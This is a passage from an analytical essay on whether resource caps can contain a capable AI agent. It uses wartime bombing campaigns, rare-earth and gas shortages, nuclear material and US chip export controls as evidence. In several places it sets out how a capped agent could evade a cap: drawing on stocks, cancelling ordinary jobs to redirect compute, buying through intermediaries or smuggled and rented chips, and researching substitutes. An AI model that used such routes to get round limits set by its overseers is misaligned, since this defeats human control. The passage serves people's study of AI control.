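In the terms used for an AI agent, Germany's repairs, dispersal and imports were acquisition, and its redesign was substitution in use. Stocks are easy to overlook because they are neither, but they let a capped agent carry on as before while it looks for a way around the cap. The planners had measured how many products needed bearings, but they could infer little from this about how quickly Germany could restore the supply or how many bearings it could save.

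The raids are weaker evidence about substitution than they seem, because the attackers gave the supply time to recover. In the later campaign against German synthetic oil, the bombers usually came back after each repair, and the plants were too large and complex to disperse easily. Monthly output fell from an average of 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September 1944. Leuna, the largest plant, was attacked 22 times and averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid until the end of the war. Germany used up nearly all its stored fuel within six months. Both industries had seemed like bottlenecks, but only the oil campaign targeted a resource that was hard to replace and kept enforcing the limit.

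### Essential goods and essential uses

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a history of Britain's food supply in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, the economist Mancur Olson argued that even food is not essential in all its uses. A country that loses part of its supply gives up the least important uses first and looks for other ways to meet the needs that remain. Britain, for example, ploughed up pasture to grow crops that people could eat directly, because raising animals produces much less food from the same land.

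Germany's nitrogen supply followed this pattern and shows its limit. Germany needed nitrogen for both explosives and fertiliser, and the raids on the oil plants destroyed much of its nitrogen production. According to the survey that Air University Press reprinted, agriculture had received 54% of the nitrogen in the 1943–44 crop year. The government planned to cut this to 25% the following year and later to nothing. Diverting nitrogen from agriculture kept munitions factories supplied for a time, but by the end of 1944 there was almost none left to divert. Production of explosives fell, and manufacturers began filling shells with a mixture that included rock salt.

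An agent under a compute cap can cancel the ordinary jobs that use the most compute to free up capacity for something dangerous. A cap that halves its total compute may therefore leave the dangerous project with as much as it had before.

Harrison and Voth also found that adaptation has a limit, but that the limit was hard to observe. Neither Britain nor Germany knew where its own limit was, and neither government wanted to find out. The German economy eventually gave way, but only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected. Someone choosing a cap for an AI agent faces similar uncertainty.

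The table applies both tests to six candidates, with separate columns for acquisition and substitution in use. The marks are rough judgements about a capable agent that has plenty of every other resource. None of the six is both a chokepoint and easy to cap in every situation.

| Resource | Enforcing a cap | Acquiring more | Substituting in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Medium: a bank can block payments from an account, but not payments that others make for the agent | Easy: most other resources can earn it | Easy: credit, barter and favours can replace it |
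| Data | Hard: copies are cheap and leave no gap | Mixed: much is public, but some records have a single owner | Mixed: reasoning can fill some gaps, but not all |
| Knowledge | Hard: nobody can measure it or take it back | Easy: an agent can read, ask or work things out | Mixed: trial and error can replace it, at a cost |
| Compute | Easy for large clusters of advanced chips, hard for ordinary servers | Hard in bulk, because few firms make the chips; easy in small amounts | Disputed: estimates of σ for AI research range from about 0 to 2.58 |
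| Physical action | Medium: machines and goods are visible, but willing helpers are scattered | Mixed: labour is for hire, but specialised equipment may not be | Hard if the outcome is physical; easy if a digital route will do |
| Privileged access | Easy if one owner controls every permission, hard if keys are shared or stolen | Mixed: it depends on how well people and systems guard it | Hard if only one system can do the job, easy if another can |

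## How scarcity, prices and invention change what is replaceable

A resource that is hard to replace this year may be easy to replace in ten. German ball-bearing production took about a year to recover from the first heavy raids, and a longer shortage gives people time to rebuild equipment, find new suppliers and invent ways to need less. But if growth makes everything except the scarce resource plentiful, the shortage can matter more than it did at the start.

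### Why shortages ease with time

In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson gave a general rule for how buyers adapt, which he named after the chemist Henry Le Chatelier. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, restate it in terms of demand. If a buyer has fully adjusted to current prices and one price changes slightly, the buyer's demand for that good responds more in the long run, when the buyer can adjust everything else too, than in the short run, when some things are fixed. Samuelson's version compares the two responses with the buyer's output, or standard of living, held constant.

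Suppose the courier that delivers the lamp firm's parcels doubles its price. In the first week the agent can do little except combine orders going to the same address. After three months it can lease a van, and after a year it can sell lamps that pack flat and fit two to a box. Each change reduces how much the agent buys from the courier.

The effect builds on itself. Using the courier less makes a van more useful, and having a van further reduces the need for the courier. Inputs used alongside the courier have the same effect. Fewer parcels mean less work for the packers, and a firm that has let two packers go will send fewer parcels. The effect therefore builds whether the other input replaces the scarce one or is used with it, as long as that relationship doesn't change. Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000), in *The LeChatelier principle*, found that the rule holds for large price changes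 on that condition. It can fail, for example, if a packing machine replaces workers in a small warehouse but needs extra workers to feed it in a large one.

Milgrom and Roberts had already extended the principle to large changes, but they assumed that some inputs can't change at all in the short run while the others change for free. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, replace this with a much weaker assumption, that a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. The inputs must also complement one another, although if there are only two they may be substitutes instead.

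Their counterexample shows why the condition on costs matters. Suppose a firm has no packing machines but would ideally have two, and its loss is the square of the distance from two. The seller supplies machines only in lots of three or more. The firm loses 4 with no machines and 1 with three, so it buys three and later settles at two, making its first response larger than its final one.

The principle concerns prices, while a cap sets a quantity, but the two are linked by the amount an agent would pay for one more unit. If demand is more responsive in the long run, an agent facing the same shortage would pay less for that unit later than at first, so the cap constrains it less each year. The principle gives only the direction of this change. Its speed depends on the shape of the adjustment costs, and even the long-run response may be close to zero. Dekel and colleagues also show that, under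 stronger assumptions, a decision-maker who plans ahead adjusts at least as fast as a series of decision-makers who each consider only their own period. An agent that expects a cap to last may therefore adapt sooner than a firm whose managers are judged on this year's results.

### Invention directed at the shortage

All this assumes that the agent chooses among existing methods. Prices also influence what people try to invent, which economists call directed technical change. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Daron Acemoglu's model, in which the direction of invention depends on σ. When σ is below 1, a shortage raises the price of the scarce input so much that buyers spend more on it in total, and inventors have most to gain by making it go further. When σ is above 1, buyers move to the plentiful input, and inventors tend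 to follow them. This is a problem for anyone choosing a cap, because the resources worth capping are those with a low σ, and a shortage of them encourages inventions that make them go further.

American energy use is a well-measured case. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, studied how the economy economised on fossil fuel after the oil shocks of the 1970s. An earlier version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), sets out the model and estimates in detail. The production function is the CES formula, with fossil energy as the scarce input and a blend of capital and labour as the other:

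q = ((1−γ)(A·k^α·l^(1−α))^ρ + γ(Aₑ·e)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here ρ depends on σ as before, q is output, k is capital, l is labour, e is fossil energy, and α and γ are weights. A measures how efficiently the economy uses capital and labour. Aₑ measures how efficiently it uses energy, so it plays the part of B in the formula for a capped agent. If the price of energy equals what one more unit adds to output, the equation can be solved for energy efficiency:

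Aₑ = (q/e) · (s/γ)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where s is the share of output that goes to pay for energy. In the American data this share rose and fell closely with the fuel price, which happens when users hardly cut back as fuel becomes dearer. Hassler and colleagues estimated the year-to-year σ at 0.054 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. At 0.054, doubling the relative price of energy would reduce its use, relative to capital and labour, by less than 4%.

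With σ near zero, the second factor in the equation stays close to 1, so Aₑ is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy. Assuming σ = 0.02, Hassler and colleagues found that Aₑ grew 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. By 2009, a unit of fossil energy supported about two and a half times as much output as in 1973.

Invention may not explain all of this. A shift from manufacturing to services would also raise output per unit of energy, as Hassler and colleagues acknowledge. They found a similar but weaker turn in manufacturing alone, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. Their measure also leaves out nuclear and hydroelectric power, so a power station that switched from oil to uranium would count as saving energy.

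When Aₑ grew faster in the 1970s, A grew more slowly, and when Aₑ slowed in the 1980s, A recovered somewhat. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a fixed research effort shifting between the two. In the version of their model where a given percentage reduction in one always yields the same percentage gain in the other, the long-run production function has a σ of exactly 1. The economy faces a ceiling at any one moment, but not over decades, because research keeps raising it.

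Their fitted trade-off is close to that case. In the long run, fossil energy use shrinks by 1.5% a year, energy efficiency grows by about 3.5%, and consumption still grows by 1.9%. Energy's share of income is a little under 7%, or about 14% if they fit the trade-off to slower movements in the data. If invention did not respond to scarcity, the share would rise towards 100%. These projections assume that research can keep raising energy efficiency as effectively as it has in the past, and a few decades of data from one country can't establish that.

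In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) apply the same idea to the whole world. A near-zero short-run σ makes prices swing sharply, while the share of income spent on the resource stays fairly stable over long periods. A price spike is therefore good evidence that a resource is hard to replace quickly, but poor evidence that it will stay hard to replace. The American figures suggest that an enforcer capping fossil fuel to hold output under a fixed ceiling would have had to halve the cap roughly every 28 years after 1973.

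### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lasers and screens. In 2009 Chinese mines produced 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. It then stopped shipments to Japan after a collision between a Chinese trawler and Japanese coast guard boats. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element, and stayed high for about five years. In the 1974 oil shock, the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

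New supply came slowly. Some firms held stocks but would not sell them for fear of running out. An Australian company opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, and the main American mine went bankrupt and restarted only in 2018. Recycling was uneconomic because most products contain so little of each element.

To see how users of rare earths responded, Alfaro and colleagues measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much of each rare earth it needs, directly or through its suppliers, weighted by how hard that element is to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them, and compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average ended up with 7.4% more of these patents. Inside China, where the supply was still plentiful,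 they found no clear effect. One Korean firm filed a patent for a position sensor without rare-earth magnets, citing the recent price rise.

Exports from the more exposed industries outside China also grew faster after 2010, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect was clearer in Europe and Japan than in the United States, where the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These results compare industries, so they don't show that the shortage left any country better off. In the model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, other countries lose heavily if technology stays fixed, but invention offsets almost all of the loss. The model's values of σ, which are well below 1 in many industries, come from the patents too, because nobody has good international data on what each industry spends on rare earths, so the patents aren't an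 independent test of the theory.

The surge in patents faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015. By the time Alfaro and colleagues wrote, China's share of rare earth mining had fallen to about 60%, but it still did about 90% of the processing. ORF America, in *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, places the bottleneck in the stages between the mine and the finished magnet. New mines outside China still have to send their ore there until someone builds plants elsewhere to separate and refine it.

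China has used that position again. In April 2025 it restricted exports of six rare earths and of rare-earth magnets in response to new American tariffs. It announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year the following month after talks with the United States. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, including some rare earths, to Japanese military users. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers the controls partly a way to gain leverage in trade negotiations. ORF America expects that planned projects could supply a significant share of American needs for magnet materials by 2028 if they reach full scale, but that the heavier elements will take longer. The year 2028 would be 18 years after the first restrictions, but for a decade of that time China exported freely and investors had little reason to build.

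### Russian gas in Germany

Germany absorbed the loss of Russian gas much faster. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports, and it stopped deliveries through the main pipeline at the end of August 2022. European wholesale prices passed €300 a megawatt-hour that month, compared with roughly €20 in ordinary years. Some industry leaders had warned that a cut-off would cause economic collapse.

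*The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, reviews how Germany adapted to the loss of Russian gas. Other countries replaced much of the missing gas, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas within a year of the invasion of Ukraine. Gas consumption fell by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries dropped sharply, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly and the recession that winter was mild. Some firms bought the energy-intensive parts of their products abroad and kept making the rest, so part of the gas they saved in Germany was burned elsewhere.

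Moll and Schularick were assessing their own forecast, since they had argued in advance that the cost would be manageable. The forecast also benefited from a mild winter and a world market with gas to sell. That market limits the comparison with a cap, because Germany lost one supplier but could still buy as much gas as it could pay for. In a worldwide gas shortage, Germany could only have cut consumption, and the cuts were painful at 20%.

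### What happens when someone uses a chokepoint

China and Russia were both using a resource to put pressure on buyers. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models how countries prepare for such pressure. In the model, a dominant country's power over another depends on how much the other would lose if it were cut off and had to use the next best supplier. Governments anticipate this and steer their economies away from the dominant supplier, for example by supporting producers at home. Each government ignores the effect on the others. When one country leaves, the dominant supplier loses some of the economies of scale that made it attractive, which gives the remaining buyers more reason to leave.

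The CES formula shows how quickly such power can fade. Let ω be the dominant supplier's share of spending on the good, and let η, which has to be above 1, be the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. Losing the dominant supplier multiplies the buyer's cost of getting the good by

(1−ω)^(−1/(η−1)).

With η at 3, this factor is 7.1 when the supplier has 98% of the market, 3.2 when it has 90%, and 1.6 when it has 60%. Most of the supplier's power comes from its last few percentage points of market share. Buyers therefore don't need to become self-sufficient, and even a small industry elsewhere may remove much of the threat.

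The same reasoning applies when the enforcer of a cap on AI agents depends on a few suppliers. Customers will accept a tolerable cap, but those who expect it to tighten will pay for alternatives, which an agent can later use. A dominant supplier can slow this down by promising to use its position sparingly, if buyers believe it.

### When abundance makes the scarce resource matter more

The formula for a capped agent also implies an opposite force, because the capped resource limits the agent more as it gains more of everything else. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and one unit of the capped resource, an agent with one unit of everything else produces 0.3% more output when it gets 1% more of the capped resource. The gain rises to 0.81% with ten units of everything else and 0.98% with a hundred, at which point the capped resource is almost the only limit on the agent's output.

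Whether the cap limits the agent more over time therefore depends on whether its other resources grow faster than the efficiency with which it uses the capped one. Hassler and colleagues proved a version of this for an economy where technology improves at fixed rates. With σ below 1, if energy efficiency improves too slowly, energy's share of income approaches 100% and energy limits output. If it improves fast enough, the share approaches zero and capital limits output instead. The two stay in balance only at one exact rate. But when researchers can choose which input to make more efficient, they shift towards whichever is holding output back, and under fairly mild assumptions the economy ends up in balance without the rate having to be exactly right by chance.

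The material in nuclear weapons is a clear case of a resource that invention has not replaced. A bomb needs material whose nuclei can sustain a fast chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Complete fission of one kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT, so no portable amount of chemical explosive could substitute for it. Every nuclear weapon since 1945 has used such material, including hydrogen bombs, which need a fission explosion to set them off. Governments spent heavily on weapons research, and designers learned to use less of the material, but they never eliminated the need for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb.

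Invention changed how states could acquire the material. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium partly by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, in a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that was among the largest buildings in the world. Gas centrifuges, which separate the heavier atoms by spinning, do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity and fit into an ordinary industrial hall, so a centrifuge plant is much easier to hide. Pakistan built its programme on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western governments revealed in 2009. Supplier countries responded by restricting exports of centrifuge parts and the special materials in them, which moved the cap from the uranium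 to the machines that enrich it.

### What predicts a lasting chokepoint

The most durable chokepoints are resources that the task itself requires, however much money is available. Chain reactions need fissile nuclei, whereas gas was one of several ways for a German factory to make heat. People can easily mistake a limit of current technology for a requirement of the task. No other known element could replace europium in the red phosphors of older screens, but manufacturers later changed the screens, and LEDs need far less europium. A good test is whether anyone could achieve the same result without the resource, using any equipment.

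Control over a resource lasts longer when supplying it depends on experience than when it depends on money or ore. Germany could buy gas from other countries within months because they already produced it. Rare-earth processing has stayed in China despite 15 years of foreign alarm because new plants need permits and skills as well as capital, and their owners risk ruin if prices fall again. If new plants take a long time to build but face no such barriers, the resource's owner can expect to lose control of it at about the time the first ones open.

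Chokepoints also last longer when few people gain by getting around them. Patenting in rare earths surged as the price rose, and the surge ended when the price fell and the restriction mattered less. A cap that affects only agents with unusually large holdings gives ordinary firms no reason to pay for a way around it, while one that makes a whole industry's work more expensive will attract research from across that industry. Keeping the cap narrow protects the enforcer less against an agent that can do its own research, since such an agent doesn't need a market to make the work worthwhile.

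A cap has to tighten as efficiency improves, so the speed of improvement matters. Energy efficiency improved by 2.5% a year, which gave governments decades to respond, and an enforcer could have tightened a cap at that pace without much trouble. If efficiency doubled every year, the cap would have to halve every year, and it would soon be too small for ordinary work.

Finally, new production must be hard to start in secret. Centrifuges made it much easier to produce enough fissile material for the first few bombs undetected, though the material remained just as necessary. Inspectors can still watch for the parts and materials that a hidden plant needs, as long as few firms make them and those firms cooperate.

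## Advanced chips: obtaining them despite a cap

Advanced AI chips have most of the features of a lasting chokepoint, since few firms can make them and a new producer needs years of experience as well as money. The largest attempt to use this chokepoint is the US controls that have restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have since obtained chips by smuggling them, renting them in other countries, buying the types that the US government allows, and making their own.

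### A cap on a country

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says they aim to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. The controls cover chips with certain characteristics, which BIS extended in October 2023, and leave weaker chips on sale. They do not limit the number of chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to stay within the rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but China then tightened the cap itself by limiting H20 imports.

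A cap on one AI agent would differ in several ways from American chip controls on China. China has its own chip industry, which an agent would normally lack. Whoever caps an agent may control the accounts and machines it uses. American officials have no authority inside China, where reselling controlled chips is legal, so they must work through sellers and other countries. China's compute is spread across dozens of competing companies, whereas an agent could put all of its compute into one project. The growth of Chinese chip production is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do. Smuggling and renting are better guides, because they mainly require money and willing intermediaries.

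### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined performance of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

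Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. One estimate starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, and Epoch AI takes this to mean at least half of the chips, but the only explicit figure for arrivals there is $510 million worth of servers. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could later locate about 86,000. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed,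 but nobody has proved where the missing processors went.

Epoch AI reduced the documented total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. To simplify the calculation, suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest reached China, and that reporting is 80% accurate. That leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the true total is about 610,000. It would be 1.5 million if they find a tenth, and 190,000 if they find four-fifths. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the width of the range comes largely from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody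 has measured it for chips.

The other estimate starts from the resale market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sold in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added chips that buyers might have imported without a seller. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion side. Averaging narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This effect is strongest when the errors are independent, but several of the same smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

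The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The report simulated how many chips smugglers moved in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the result to 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, counted only the cases it could document in procurement and trade records.

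| Source | What it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Estimated total, in chips | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| C4ADS | Documented purchases by universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
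| C4ADS | Documented shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million |

The three estimated totals agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Most of the difference between the totals comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI counted only about a quarter more chips than CNAS, but it assumed that more of them were H100s or similar and fewer were older models. For 2025, it assumed more chips from Nvidia's newest generation than ChinaTalk did.

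Measured in compute, the C4ADS figures are thousands of times smaller than the estimates, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the volume. The two are compatible because large diversions rarely appear in public records under the name of the chip. Still, the gap shows how much of the larger estimates depends on a few criminal cases and on assumptions about unobserved diversions.

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That premium would hardly deter a rich buyer. In the earlier example, the agent could exceed its cap even when trading other resources for the capped one at a hundred to one. Any limit would therefore have to come from how many chips smugglers can deliver. The premium is also large enough to attract sellers. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million on three reported deals, compared with an annual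 budget of about $55 million for enforcing all US export controls.

Even the documented cases are large relative to a cap on an agent. A few dozen chips make little difference to a country's compute, but they could be enough to run a dangerous system that someone else had already trained. A state-level cap can therefore hold down national totals and still leave plenty of chips within reach of an individual agent.

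### Rented chips and approved sales

Epoch AI's figures cover only chips that physically entered China. They leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed until November 2026. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Some of that capacity runs ordinary servers, so it can't be used to calculate the number of AI chips, but it suggests that renting is a major way Chinese companies get access to them.

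On 19 November 2026 BIS brought in a rule to close this route, saying it aimed to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another listed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work.

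Data centres must now find out who owns their customers, and suppliers must treat a refusal to provide that information as a warning sign. The rule also applies to chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that existing providers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule covers training a model on rented chips and then supplying it to a Chinese company, since the company could otherwise get the model without renting chips itself. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, but American companies that report them are exempt.

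The rule moves enforcement from the chip to the customer. Renting is easier to reverse than smuggling, because a provider can quickly cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. But BIS can't inspect foreign data centres as it can a port, and it depends on their operators to investigate their own customers. Its main threat against operators is to withhold future chips. Nobody yet has evidence of how well this works. The limit of 750 chips would also be far too high for capping a single agent, and a lower limit would mean checking many more customers.

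Washington has also approved direct sales to China of about 880,000 older US chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported by The Korea Times. Since an H200 counts the same as an H100 under the US measure, full delivery would add more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

Far fewer chips have been delivered than approved, so counting approvals would greatly exaggerate the supply from this route. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), on a Chinese business site, summarises Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026. Some Chinese customers had been allowed to buy H200s since February, but Nvidia couldn't sell all the approved chips, and the sales came to less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. At $25,000 a chip, the price in several of the H100 cases that Epoch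 AI lists, that is at most about 36,000 chips. Nvidia said it was hard to offer a competitive chip that both governments would approve, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### Huawei's chips

China's main domestic supplier of AI chips is Huawei, which sells them under the name Ascend. According to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and aimed to produce around 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips that year.

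At a press session in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Nvidia's Chinese market share was hard to measure but that "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA", according to Huawei's published summary (2026). Huawei gave no data to support this, according to the wire report on Boursorama, a French financial site. Three months earlier, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were expected to dominate China's market for AI servers.

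The claim is plausible, but Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia without increasing its chip production. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said it fell to zero. Market share also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei's share can rise even while China has too few chips overall.

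Xu said in the same session that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Manufacturing problems are one cause of the shortage. US controls keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly gets a yield below 50% on them, meaning that more than half don't work. The yield at TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, is about 90%. SMIC and its partners are trying to expand capacity for such chips fivefold within two years.

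Some of the Chinese chips also contain foreign parts. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million dies, the main processor pieces, for the 910B after the controls began, and that these reached Huawei through intermediaries. TSMC says it has complied with the rules, and it stopped supplying the customer involved and reported the matter. Two million dies is a large number compared with Huawei's reported output in 2024. If the estimate is right, part of what looks like domestic production came from abroad, and Huawei may have been using a stock that will run out, much as German manufacturers used up their stores of ball bearings.

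Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects thousands into systems that each work as a single computer, and said in September that it was deploying and testing one with 256,000 chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, an earlier chip. If each system contains 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does, and each chip performs at 60% of an H100, as tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek found, those systems amount to about 230,000 H100-equivalents. But this approach requires Huawei to obtain more chips, and so more of every part that goes into them.

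### High-bandwidth memory

The part in shortest supply is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Some chips that only run trained models can use ordinary memory, but chips for training large models, such as the Ascend series, need HBM. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue, South Korea's Samsung had 33%, and the American company Micron had 18%.

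In December 2024 the United States barred sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aims of that month's rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The ban shifted the chokepoint from the finished processor to one of its components. As China made more processors, the memory shortage increasingly limited how many complete chips it could ship, as in Jones's economy of weak links.

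China's best hope of making HBM in volume is CXMT, the country's largest maker of conventional memory. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type, to several Chinese chip designers and plans to start limited production. Its yields are only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so it has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get each usable one. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. These figures come from two anonymous sources, and neither company confirmed them.

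Lack of money is not holding CXMT back. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that the company made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same months of 2025. It is the world's fourth-largest maker of conventional memory, with about a tenth of the market. Its difficulty with HBM suggests that skill in making conventional memory carries over slowly to HBM, especially without the best equipment.

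In 2025 Huawei also announced two types of HBM of its own design, and the first product to use its 950PR chip, launched in March 2026, carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a domestic substitute or a foreign product under a Huawei name. Tom's Hardware lists several smaller Chinese firms with links to Huawei or plans for HBM, but found no confirmed production at any of them.

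Other reports suggest Huawei still depends on foreign memory. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by *The Information*. Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next major chip would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said the unofficial price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Stan's publication did not verify the account, and a single broker is weak evidence for a market price. However, the Reuters sources also said HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

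Higher memory costs have made finished chips more expensive. Reuters found that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese makers had raised prices by 20% to 50%. Huxiu puts the price of Huawei's 950PR at more than 80,000 yuan, up from about 60,000 at the start of the year.

### Whether the cap leaked or held

On one reading of this record, the controls leaked and also strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. Smuggling may have raised China's compute by half, and rented chips add more. Nvidia has told investors that being largely shut out of China's data centres is helping its competitors gain customers and developers. Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while bans force its companies to innovate. He has an obvious commercial interest, but some events fit his account. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before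 Nvidia's, and has released tools that let programmers use the same code on both. This weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages, the software that developers have built around its chips for almost two decades. Huawei's growth counts as a failure when measured against the controls' stated aim of impairing China's chip industry.

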